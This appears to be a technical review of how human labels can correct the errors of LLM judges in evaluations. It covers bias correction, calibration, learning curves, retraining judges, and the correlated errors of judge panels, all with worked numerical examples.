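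This judge has a J of 0.85, far higher than in Fiedler's experiments, so the amplification is slight. The improvement appears as a loss because the change in sensitivity is about as large as the improvement. If the developer knows only that each error rate differs by at most 3 points between versions, the observed loss of 0.25 points is compatible with any true change from −3.8 to +3.2 points. Labels from both versions can remove the bias.

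### Evidence that corrections do carry over

The best evidence for sharing a correction between models comes from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore. In it, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students and then judged one another's comments. The judges typically recognised over 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones.

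People had labelled the comments of six of the models. Jain and colleagues assumed that each judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model it grades. They searched for the judges' error rates and the models' true shares of valid comments that best fit the results for all 196 combinations of judge and model, with a penalty for departing from the human labels. To test this method, they hid the labels of some models and estimated those models' shares of valid comments from the rest.

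With no labelled models, the largest error was 15.8 points. One labelled model reduced it to the level of the best voting scheme, and five to 1.2 points. The 1.2 is an average over six runs, each leaving out one model, so individual errors could be larger.

An average error of 1.2 points is small for judges this lenient. With a J of about 0.2, a one-point change in a single judge's sensitivity would move a Rogan-Gladen estimate by more than 4 points. Either the judges' error rates barely changed from model to model, or the changes mostly cancelled out across the 14 judges.

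But the six models were also very similar:

| Model | Share of comments that were valid |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.8% |
| Qwen Coder Plus | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek 2.5 | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.4% |

Guessing that each model would match the median of the other five, without using the judges, gives an average error of 1.8 points. The method's average error is 1.2 points, an improvement of about 0.6. Only GPT-4 is hard to guess this way, with an error of 6.6 points. The method did better there, since its error on every left-out model was no higher than the best voting scheme's 4.4 points on the same data. These results are good evidence that a correction can carry over between models of similar ability on one narrow task, but little evidence that it would hold for a new model much better than the labelled ones. The method's average error is also too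 large to rank the four models in the middle of the table.

Annotating roughly 5,000 comments from five of the models took about 200 person-hours. A developer could instead label a random sample of a new model's comments. About 290 labels would give the same average error as the shared correction, 1.2 points, and would take about 11 hours at the same speed. A developer starting with no labels would therefore have to use the shared correction on about 18 new models before it saved time. The correction makes much more sense for a developer who already has the old labels.

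Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose reusing a correction but checking it on each new system. They compared five systems on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They fitted a curve from judge scores to reference labels on a base system, then used a small labelled sample from each of the other systems to test whether the curve's average error was zero. The curve passed for a clone of the base system, a more expensive model and a version with different instructions. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful system, overestimating its average score by 0.31. When the test fails, the developer should fit a new correction or decline to report a score.

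With labels on 5% of the prompts, the method put 99% of pairs in the right order at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Two features of the experiment made this easier. The reference labels came from GPT-5, which may agree with an LLM judge more than people do, and four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful system.

Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, the curve also assumes that answers with a given judge score are equally good on average, whichever system wrote them. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this assumption and Lee and colleagues' condition can both hold only if the judge is perfect or the systems are equally good. In the worked example, 74% of the answers from A that the judge passes are correct, as are 45% of those it fails. Applying these shares to B gives an estimated accuracy of 0.604 instead of 0.65, even though the judge's error rates are the same on both models.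 A developer who reuses a correction on a new model needs to know which relationship is stable, and finding out requires labels from that model.

A small check will catch a large error, such as the one on the unhelpful system, but will usually miss the smaller errors that matter in close comparisons. Suppose a shared correction puts B at 0.70 when the true rate is 0.65. The average of 100 labels on B has a standard error of 0.048, so the check would detect this error only about 18% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 710 labels. With those same labels, PPI++ could estimate B's true rate directly to within about 3 points, without the shared correction.

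### The cost of labelling every model

The remedy is to label some answers from every model or version in the comparison and to fit a separate correction for each. For two models, Fiedler points out, this doubles the cost if each model gets as many labels as the shared correction used. But the developer can also divide the original number of labels between the models. Fiedler tried both approaches in biology, mathematics, law and engineering, with two judges in each subject. Averaging over the eight comparisons gives these distances between the estimated gap and the true one:

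| Method | Labels | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | none | 7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | one set, all from Qwen | 15 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | two sets, one from each model | 7 points |
| PPI++, separate | one set, divided between the models | 4 points |
| PPI++, separate | two sets, one from each model | 4 points |

The shared correction left the estimate about twice as far from the truth as no correction did. Dividing the same number of labels between the models and using PPI++ gave a closer estimate than sharing did in seven of the eight comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, because both judges graded the same answers.

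A developer whose product changes often needs one new set of labels per version, because the labels on the previous version remain usable. The size of that set depends on the difference the developer wants to detect. In Schultzberg's example, the developer would need about 3,100 labels from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point improvement with PPI++ and a very large test set, compared with about 9,000 without a judge. Labelling both versions' answers to the same tasks would reduce these numbers. A new set of prompts or a new jailbreak can also change the judge's error rates, so each needs its own labels.

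## How far labels improve a single judge's verdicts

With labels from every model, a developer can make each model's average score accurate even if many individual verdicts stay wrong. In the running example, labels couldn't improve the verdicts because the rule's only input was "pass" or "fail". Labels can help more if the developer applies them to the judge's numerical score, its instructions or its underlying model.

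### Turning scores into probabilities

Suppose a judge gives each answer a probability of being correct, and a developer labels 100 answers at each of three levels:

| Judge's probability | Share of answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 60% |
| 0.60 | 30% |

This judge is overconfident. If it passes every answer it rates above 0.5, it passes all 300 and makes 130 mistakes. If the developer replaces each probability with the observed share, the answers in the last row fail, and the mistakes drop to 90.

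This improvement doesn't take many labels, because the developer only needs to know whether each group's share is above or below one half. With 25 labels on the last group, the observed share would be on the wrong side of one half less than 2% of the time.

The other 90 mistakes are much harder to remove. For example, the judge might score a wrong answer 0.99 and a correct one 0.60. Calibration changes the scores to 0.80 and 0.30, so the wrong answer still ranks higher. No *monotone* map, meaning one that never puts a lower score above a higher one, can rank the correct answer higher, so no pass mark can fail the wrong answer and pass the correct one. More labels would only make the estimates of the three percentages more precise.

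The two most common maps are both monotone. *Platt scaling* fits two numbers, a and b:

log-odds of the new probability = a × log-odds of the judge's probability + b

With a = 0.5 and b = −0.9, the three levels in the table become 0.80, 0.55 and 0.33, which is close to the observed shares. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) restricts a to values of zero or more, so the map can't reverse the order of the judge's scores. *Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. If 40% of the answers scored 0.90 were correct and 50% of those scored 0.60, it would merge the two groups and give both 45%. It can fit more irregular patterns than Platt scaling can, but it has to estimate more numbers, so it is more likely to overfit a small set of labels.

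*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) fitted isotonic curves to three judges that were stricter than doctors, mainly using 300 expert-panel scores of AI diagnoses. The curves removed the average gap between judges and doctors by construction. But they raised every score while the maximum stayed at 5, which squeezed the scores into a narrower range.

Calibration also has to match the decision the scores will be used for. When Lyu and Thompson converted judges' scores into predicted worker ratings and then applied the pass mark of 7, the estimated share of acceptable answers was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Predicted ratings cluster around the average, so too few of them reach 7. A developer who needs a pass-or-fail verdict should calibrate the probability of passing directly.

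Even a correct mapping from a judge's scores to human ratings is limited by how well the judge ranks answers. Lyu and Thompson's median judge ordered pairs of answers the same way the workers did 63% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Reading a learning curve

A *learning curve* shows how error changes with the number of labels, n. Researchers often fit this formula:

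error(n) = floor + a × n^(−b)

The second term is the estimation error, and the floor is the error that would remain with unlimited labels. If b is 0.5, quadrupling the number of labels halves the estimation error.

The floor is hard to measure because it lies beyond the data. Here are two imaginary judges:

| Labels | Error with a floor of 10% (a = 0.8, b = 0.5) | Error with no floor (a = 0.6, b = 0.25) |
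|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 64 | 20.0% | 21.2% |
| 256 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 4,096 | 11.3% | 7.5% |

With up to 256 labels, the two judges' error rates never differ by much more than a percentage point, which is about the standard error of a test on 1,000 items. But at 256 labels one judge has almost stopped improving, while the other will halve its error by the time it has 4,096.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, ran into this problem with a small model that sorts messages, for example by the department that should handle them. Its accuracy rose from 74.3% with 143 training labels to 86.9% with 2,818. The best-fitting curve levelled off at 99.9%, although a second labeller agreed with the answer key on only about 97% of items. Curves forced to level off at 94%, 96% or 98% fitted nearly as well. Khan and Misri therefore rely only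 on the slope near the end of their data, where 100 more labels raised accuracy by about 0.11 points and gaining two more points would take about twice as many labels. A language model wrote all the labels, so the figures may not hold for human labels.

The error remaining at a precisely measured floor may still be reducible, because the floor is specific to one judge and one way of using the labels, and includes that method's approximation error. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) describes a model that uses a judge's answers to several questions to predict how particular people would rate a conversation. Its predictions were reasonably good with a fifth of the 741 labelled conversations and had almost stopped improving at 80%. The researchers concluded that further progress would need more questions, better modelling of each question or data aimed at the remaining mistakes.

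### Putting labels into the instructions

A developer can also show labelled examples to the judge, or to a model that turns them into rules. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, tested both on search results that professional assessors had graded for relevance. In their main method, Claude Opus 5.5 reads a query and the official grading guidelines, then writes three short programs that grade passages. The verdict is the programs' average grade, rounded down. For a query about when the Salvation Army was founded, a program checks whether a passage is about the organisation, whether it gives the founding date and whether that is its main subject. When labels are available, Claude is also given some graded passages for the query and must derive general rules from them.

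Agichtein and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement with the assessors, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. On the three collections they used to develop the method, 16 labels per query raised alpha by 0.096 to 0.166. More than half of that gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade, and going from 12 to 16 added at most 0.024.

The labels mostly corrected where the programs drew the line between grades. In the 2019 and 2020 collections, the programs without labels gave the lowest grade to more than a quarter of the passages that assessors had given the highest grade. With 16 labels, that share fell to 1% and 8%, respectively.

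Agichtein and colleagues also tried 64 labels per query:

| Collection | Alpha, no labels | Alpha, 16 labels | Alpha, 64 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL 2019 | 0.613 | 0.756 | 0.785 |
| TREC DL 2020 | 0.483 | 0.649 | 0.724 |
| TREC DL 2021 | 0.653 | 0.750 | 0.826 |
| TREC DL 2022 | 0.549 | 0.702 | 0.734 |
| TREC DL 2023 | 0.490 | 0.607 | 0.651 |
| Robust04 | 0.392 | 0.424 | 0.505 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.508 | 0.626 | 0.613 |

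On average, the first 16 labels added 0.118 and the next 48 added 0.046, about an eighth as much per label. The results for 64 labels come from single runs without significance tests, and the researchers treat differences below 0.04 in such runs as ties. By that standard, the extra labels helped on four of the seven collections.

The choice of passages to label mattered more than the number of labels. Labelling the three passages that ranked highest in a keyword search changed alpha by at most 0.031, probably because they didn't cover all the grades. In another test, each query had 64 labels, but on average fewer than five were on relevant passages. Programs written with these labels marked about a quarter of all passages as relevant, when the true share was half, and agreed with the assessors less than programs written without any labels. The gains from 16 labels are therefore somewhat optimistic,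 because the researchers used the assessors' grades to pick a balanced set, and a developer starting without labels wouldn't have those grades.

Reusing the same labels to correct Claude's programs didn't work. When Claude revised the programs after seeing their mistakes on the 16 labelled passages, the error rate on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%, but alpha on all other passages changed by no more than 0.006.

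Putting labelled examples in a judge's prompt has had mixed results. In Agichtein and colleagues' tests, 16 labels per query raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's alpha by between 0.035 and 0.078 on the five DL collections, and 64 labels raised it by between 0.105 and 0.150, but alpha barely changed on the other two collections. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports that examples in the prompt performed poorly, whereas recalibrating the judge's output with a simple logistic regression consistently improved accuracy. The results may differ because Agichtein and colleagues took their examples from the same query as the passages to be graded, which made the examples unusually relevant.

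### Retraining the judge

Fine-tuning changes the judge's own weights, so unlike a monotone map it can reorder answers. The price is a much larger estimation error. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, compared it with a simpler method called reweighting. The judge first compares two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, and the labels then determine only how much each attribute counts. These are the average rates of agreement with the reference labels for four judges, on 17 datasets of paired answers:

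| Training labels | Reweighting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| 544 | 67.5% | not tested |
| 1,088 | 68.2% | not tested |
| 2,176 | 69.0% | not tested |
| 4,352 | 70.3% | 67.0% |
| 35,156 | 71.9% | 72.6% |

With 4,352 labels, fine-tuning did not improve the judges on average, while reweighting made most of its eventual gain. With eight times as many labels, fine-tuning beat reweighting on three of the four judges. In a separate test of nine judges on three datasets, once there were 128 to 256 labels per dataset, each further doubling improved reweighting by less than a percentage point.

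Some of those labels came from AI models or benchmark answer keys. On the nine datasets that people had labelled, reweighting raised 21 judges' average agreement with the human labels from 62% to 67%, using about 1,300 to 3,000 labels per dataset. The judges still disagreed with the human choice about a third of the time, although people often disagree with each other about such choices.

Search relevance shows a similar crossover with human labels. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) proposes training a separate small model for each query. On all seven collections, such classifiers trained on 16 labels per query agreed with assessors less than Agichtein and colleagues' programs did. The original classifiers, trained on more labels, did much better on the 2020 collection. Their alpha for relevant versus irrelevant was 0.81 with 64 or 128 labels,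 0.83 with 192 and 0.88 with 256, compared with 0.67 for the programs with 16. Agreement was still rising at 256 labels, but these scores overstate it because some queries had almost no relevant passages and others had almost nothing else. On the 28 queries with more than 50 relevant passages, the 64-label classifier scored 0.68.

High accuracy after fine-tuning can also be misleading. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two small judges to find the step at which an AI agent went wrong. Both reached nearly 100% accuracy on new cases, whereas the larger of the two had scored about 50% before training. The researchers then let the agent's reasoning continue after the mistake, which didn't change the correct answer. The fine-tuned judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, but the larger judge had lost only 4.5 points on the same test before fine-tuning. The judges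 had learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped. More labels of the same kind would have reinforced this shortcut, and a test set from the same source couldn't reveal it.

Larger training sets aren't always better either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models, which are judges that score other models' answers during training, on almost all the popular public sets of preferences. The paper's own curated mixture produced better results than any single set or all of them combined.

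There is little evidence about much larger numbers of human labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) covers training sets from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, but a larger reward model supplied the preferences. Its results therefore show how well one model can learn to imitate another, which is probably easier than predicting human preferences.

### When to change the judge or the rubric instead

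Errors in setting the judge's threshold fall early, often within the first few dozen labels, while ranking errors fall slowly, over thousands of labels. Some ranking errors don't fall at all unless the judge can detect what distinguishes the answers. In those cases, changing the judge or the rubric can reduce error more than adding labels.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared several ways of instructing a judge. They measured the average distance from experts' scores as a share of the scale, so lower is better. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

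| Task | Original rubric | Rubric rewritten by a model | Rubric split into parts | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.202 |
| Harmful replies (HarmBench) | 0.098 | 0.436 | 0.235 | 0.469 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| Ordering DNA online | 0.038 | 0.133 | 0.086 | 0.188 |

The optimised prompt came from software that tries many versions and keeps the one with the lowest error on a validation set. This prompt increased the error in 19 of the 20 combinations of judge and task. Dev and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the validation set was artificial. GPT-4.1 wrote the examples and another model checked their grades. The result shows the danger of replacing human labels with artificial ones when optimising a prompt, but it isn't evidence against optimising on human labels.

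A different rubric format helped some weaker judges. When Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the biology answers for one required element at a time, its error fell from 0.263 to 0.155 without any training labels. The same change slightly increased GPT-4.1's error.

Replacing the judge made an even bigger difference. With the same rubric on HarmBench, Prometheus, an older model fine-tuned for grading, had an error of 0.346, compared with 0.098 for GPT-4.1. Dev and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to Prometheus's weaker base model.

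Whether a better judge or more labels will help more depends on what the judge is getting wrong. Cao and colleagues' results include a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, and a far larger one, Kimi K3. On JudgeBench, the task is mostly to spot which answer is correct, while SHP records which replies people preferred in online discussions:

| Judge | JudgeBench | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, no labels | 81.2% | 54.1% |
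| Qwen3.5-4B, reweighted with labels | 66.2% | 66.0% |
| Kimi K3, no labels | 93.5% | 59.6% |

On SHP, using 3,000 labels with the small judge improved verdicts more than switching to the larger model did, because the small judge mainly lacked information about what these readers valued. On JudgeBench, 463 labels made the small judge worse. Labels can help set how much correctness counts towards a verdict, but that doesn't help if the judge can't identify correct answers. Also, 463 labels are few for fitting 87 weights.

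Before buying more labels, a developer can estimate how much they would help. This involves setting some labels aside, fitting the correction on half of the rest and then on all of them, and comparing the two errors on the labels set aside. If the error follows the usual curve, the next doubling will reduce it by less than this one did. When the reduction is already small, it makes sense to try another judge or a clearer rubric on the same labelled items. Adding judges to form a panel is less attractive because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, each additional judge also uses up calibration labels.

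## What labels can do about errors that judges share

A developer can ask several judges and take a majority vote. This removes many of the mistakes that judges make separately, but not those where most of the judges are wrong about the same answer. LLM judges often err together, so a large panel is much less reliable than it would be if they erred independently. With labelled data, the developer can measure the error this causes but correct only part of it.

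### How many votes a panel is worth

Suppose each of k judges has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of φ. The variance of their average error is

variance = (σ²/k) × [ 1 + (k − 1)φ ]

If φ is 0, the variance falls as 1/k. If φ is 1, it doesn't fall at all. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the *effective number of votes*, which is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise:

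effective votes = k / [ 1 + (k − 1)φ ]

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula, which comes from survey statistics, to nine LLM judges. Their mean error correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, which is 2.56 here:

| Judges | Effective votes if φ = 0.391 | Effective votes if φ = 0.1 |
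|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.68 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 3.57 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 9.17 |
| Unlimited | 2.56 | 10.00 |

Kohli's judges were wrong on 32% of items on average. At that error rate, two judges would both be wrong on about 10% of items if their errors were independent, but with the correlation of 0.391 they are both wrong on about 19%.

A developer needs labels to calculate φ, because it depends on when judges are wrong, not just on when they agree. Kohli's estimate stabilised after about 200 to 300 labelled items, which is a modest number to label to find out whether more judges are worth paying for.

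### Nine judges against one

Kohli's panel had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges graded 1,000 items from each of three parts of ChaosNLI, with the majority view of 100 people as the reference label. In MNLI and SNLI, the two parts Lail also used, a judge decides how two sentences are related. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more likely of two explanations. Kohli also used 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark where one answer in each pair is known to be better.

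To estimate what independent judges would achieve, Kohli measured how often each judge made each kind of mistake, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. Kohli then simulated judges that made mistakes at these rates but voted independently. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts:

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of nine | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
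| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Dawid-Skene weights (no labels) | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weights from each judge's accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weights from error correlations | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The panel tied with the best single judge on MNLI and did worse than it on the other three sets. Kohli picked the best judge using the same items on which it was compared with the panel. This raises that judge's score a little, but hardly by the 6.5 points by which it beat the panel on SNLI.

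The real panel was also 7 to 22 points less accurate than the simulated one. This comparison is hard on the real panel because some items may mislead language models without making people disagree, and the simulation treats these as ordinary items. But the reason judges make the same errors doesn't matter to a developer.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't stop them from sharing errors. The three pairs with the most similar errors each consisted of models from two different companies, and the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60. Dropping Gemini raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points. When Kohli told the judges to reason step by step, their errors became more alike, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

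Kohli concludes that established ways of combining votes close at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when the correct answers are known. The conclusion is fair, but the 11% doesn't measure what labels contribute. It comes from AlphaNLI, where the Dawid-Skene method inferred each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without using labels. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. Weights based on error correlations, which also require labels, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

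The best and simplest use of labels in these tests was to find the most accurate judge and drop the others. On three of the four sets, this beat every way of combining the votes.

Running one judge several times is even less useful than asking different judges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs that tests whether judges can tell which answer follows the instructions. Errors across repeated runs correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Five runs are therefore worth less than 1.05 independent votes for Qwen3 and about 1.3 or 1.4 for MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one run, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

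Yang and colleagues predicted these results closely by assuming that a judge's chance of being right varies from item to item. When the correlation is high, most of these chances are close to 0 or 1, so another run nearly always repeats the verdict. Their model's predictions on LLMBar were typically off by 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 points for a model that assumed independent votes. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their votes were independent.

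### Whether labels make weak judges worth keeping

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues against dropping the weaker judges. With unlimited labels this must be right, because a rule for combining verdicts can always ignore the useless ones. Even a judge that is right only 30% of the time can be as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the developer could learn from the labels to reverse its verdicts.

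Li tested this on four benchmarks of paired answers, with panels of 38 to 174 judges. Li used half of the pairs as labelled data to weight the judges by accuracy, combine their votes into one score and convert that score into a probability with a three-parameter curve. Li used the other half to measure the *log loss*, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer). It is 0 for a judge that is always certain and right, and 0.693 for one that always gives 50%.

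On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, the full panel had a log loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate judges. The full panel also beat the top five on the other three benchmarks. This looks like strong evidence that labels can make weak judges useful.

But the losses are implausibly low. On JudgeBench, the full panel picked the correct answer in 74% of pairs before calibration, and its log loss afterwards was 0.016. Each wrong verdict has a log loss of at least 0.693, so an average of 0.016 means that at most 2.3% of verdicts were wrong. Calibrating a single score mostly moves the threshold for choosing an answer, so it shouldn't remove nearly all the errors. Yet Li reports that calibration raised the accuracy of even a simple majority vote on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%.

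The most likely explanation is how Li coded the answers. Datasets of this kind often store each pair as a better answer and a worse one, and Li describes scoring the added judges' verdicts as correct or incorrect. If 1 always stands for the correct answer, every label is a 1. The calibration curve then learns to predict 1 regardless of the judges' verdicts, and this always matches the label.

Li doesn't report what share of the labels were 1, so this is an inference, but other results fit it. Two more flexible methods reached a loss of 0.001 on all four benchmarks, the lowest possible value because Li caps probabilities at 0.999. Li attributes this to the methods memorising the labelled pairs, but that wouldn't produce perfect predictions on different pairs. Li also checked that the method fails on random labels, but this doesn't rule out the problem because random labels aren't all the same.

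Zhu and colleagues also studied LLMBar, but their combination of seven judges still had a mean squared error of 0.186 with 300 labels. Li's log loss of 0.012 on the same benchmark implies a mean squared error of at most 0.012. Li used 53 judges, but extra judges with correlated errors are unlikely to explain a fifteenfold difference.

If every label really was a 1, the comparison between full and selected panels doesn't measure how well either recognises a correct answer. A rule that ignored the judges and always answered 0.999 would have beaten both. Li could measure this by randomly choosing which answer in each pair counts as 1 and rerunning the analysis.

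The accuracies before calibration don't have this problem, and they were higher with selection. The five best judges were right on 79.3% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 73.9% for the full panel. On RewardBench, the figures were 95.9% and 93.6%. This agrees with Kohli's results.

Li's main benchmarks all have an answer that counts as correct. In Appendix D, Li uses six sets of subjective preferences to test whether outside information can show which comparisons are less reliable. Li tried more than ten signals, such as the annotator's English proficiency and the number of reviews. On four sets, using the best signal changed the log loss by 0.0002 or less, and on the other two it made the predictions worse. This experiment doesn't test the main claim, because it doesn't compare full panels with selected ones. It does suggest that comparisons likely to mislead a judge are hard to identify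 from outside information.

### How many judges a set of labels can support

More judges can't hurt when labels are unlimited, but they can when labels are scarce. Zhu and colleagues divide a panel's error, beyond that of the best possible predictor, into four parts:

excess error ≈ approximation + path + estimation + selection

Approximation and estimation error are the same kinds of error as in a single judge's correction, but the choice of judges now affects both. Path error comes from using limited labels to decide the order in which judges join the panel, and selection error comes from using a limited validation set to choose among the fitted rules. Adding a judge can reduce approximation error, but it tends to increase the other errors because there are more options to compare and more quantities to estimate.

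This explains why simple ways of combining judges usually beat a table with a cell for every combination of verdicts. Even with the most labels, the best tables on the four real benchmarks used an average of only 2.5 to 4.1 of the seven judges. Adding terms for pairs of judges to the simple rules didn't help, and slightly increased the error on three of the benchmarks. The votes of real judges therefore seem to contain little information that a weighted vote misses.

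These rules helped only slightly when the labels were people's preferences. On a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena, the best simple rule had a mean squared error of 0.232 with 400 labels, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%.

In the artificial data where the table eventually won, the correct label depended on whether an odd or even number of six judges voted yes. A weighted vote can't express such a rule, however many labels the developer collects. The share of new items with a combination of votes that no labelled item had fell from 77% with 16 labels to zero with 512, which explains the sharp fall in the table's error. Labels can therefore uncover a complicated pattern in the votes, but only if the pattern exists and the labelled items cover the combinations of votes.

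### When judges share an error unequally

The formula for effective votes describes an average that weights every judge equally, so it doesn't limit what a developer can learn from the judges' scores. Suppose judge A's score is an answer's quality plus a bonus for length, and judge B's is the quality plus twice that bonus. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so by the formula they are worth one vote together. But doubling A's score and subtracting B's gives the quality exactly, and a simple regression on labelled answers would find these weights. If both judges gave the same bonus, no weighting of their scores could remove it, and the developer would have to measure length separately.

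In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) look for such weights without labels. Their method assumes that each judge's score combines the answer's quality with other hidden factors that affect several judges. It estimates all these factors from how the scores vary together, and assumes that the strongest shared factor is quality. On a set of peer reviews, one of the other factors had a correlation of 0.49 with review length.

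CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. Its largest reduction in error was 26.8%, compared with a majority vote on the UltraFeedback dataset. Compared with a plain average of the scores on that dataset, the reduction was 9%. The results were less consistent when judges had to classify answers or choose between them. On SHP, the set of online discussions, one version of CARE was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, while a majority vote was right 62.6% of the time. A developer would need labels to know which version to use.

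Labels also matter if the judges agree more about length than about quality, because CARE would then treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor. This shouldn't take many labels, since there are only a few factors to choose from. With 50 ratings, the correlation between a factor and human opinion has a standard error of about 0.14 or less.

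Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as other ways of combining votes, because models from one company make only slightly more similar errors than models from different companies. This objection isn't convincing, because CARE doesn't assume that shared influences are grouped by company, and Kohli didn't test it.

Agreement between judges can be evidence about whether an answer is right. Suppose two judges each pass half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so neither verdict is informative alone. But they give the same verdict on 90% of wrong answers and only 20% of right ones. Both judges then pass 45% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half of all answers are right, an answer that both judges pass has only an 18% chance of being right.

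In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) model how judges' votes depend on each other. They use an *Ising model*, a statistical model from physics, with one parameter for each judge's tendency to vote yes and another for each pair's tendency to vote alike. The pair parameters can differ between right and wrong answers. They prove that in some cases a rule that treats judges as independent keeps getting a fixed share of answers wrong however many judges vote, while a rule that accounts for their agreement becomes almost perfect as more judges vote.

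A model fitted without labels to the votes of six judges was more accurate than a weighted vote that assumed the judges were independent. Accuracy rose from 82% to 90% on the relevance of search passages, from 72% to 79% on toxic comments and from 61% to 68% on summaries. These gains are much larger than any that Kohli found, though the tasks and most of the judges were different.

Most of the improvement seems to come from giving less weight to judges that duplicate one another. In a later test with ten judges, Balasubramanian and colleagues also tried a simpler model in which pairs of judges are equally likely to agree on right and wrong answers. This model reduces to a weighted vote, but its accuracy was within 1.3 points of the full model's on all three tasks, and slightly higher on summaries. A developer with enough labels could find similar weights by ordinary regression.

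### An average or a single verdict

The dispute over panels largely disappears once the developer decides whether they want to estimate an average or get a correct verdict on each answer. A random sample of labels can be used to measure the bias of nine judges just as it can for one, so a shared error is no harder to subtract from an average than any other error. However, the shared error weakens the correlation between the panel's verdicts and the labels, so the panel reduces the number of labels needed by less than independent judges would.

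Disagreement among judges can help identify individual verdicts that are wrong, but it misses some errors. Kohli's panel of nine judges was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 MNLI items. The judges disagreed on 251 of these and all gave the same wrong answer on the other 29. If people relabelled all 681 items on which the judges disagreed, accuracy would rise from 72% to 97%, but those 29 errors would remain among the 319 unanimous verdicts.

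Labels can at least show how much to trust a unanimous verdict. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, but 9.1% were. Suppose a panel unanimously passes 10,000 answers, of which 9% are wrong. By labelling 400 of them at random, the developer can estimate this error rate to within about 3 percentage points. The developer then knows that roughly 900 answers are wrong, but has found only about 36 of them. The other wrong answers have the same votes as the right ones, so no rule based on the votes alone can find them.

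Information other than the judges' votes could change this. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 answers cite a source that doesn't exist, and that 600 of these are wrong. The 400 random labels would include about 40 such answers, around 24 of them wrong, which is enough to reveal the pattern. Reversing the panel's verdict on all 1,000 would correct 600 errors but create 400 new ones. Having people check those 1,000 answers would find the 600 errors without creating new ones, and would take 1.7 labels per error instead of the 11 needed for random checks.

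Sometimes the verdict itself suggests that the judges are wrong. On 26 of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, the panel's answer was "contradiction", although only 16.5% of all the items were contradictions. A developer with labels would learn to trust that verdict less. But Li looked for useful signals in preference data and failed to find any, which suggests that a developer can't count on finding one. Labels also won't reveal an error that people share with the judges.

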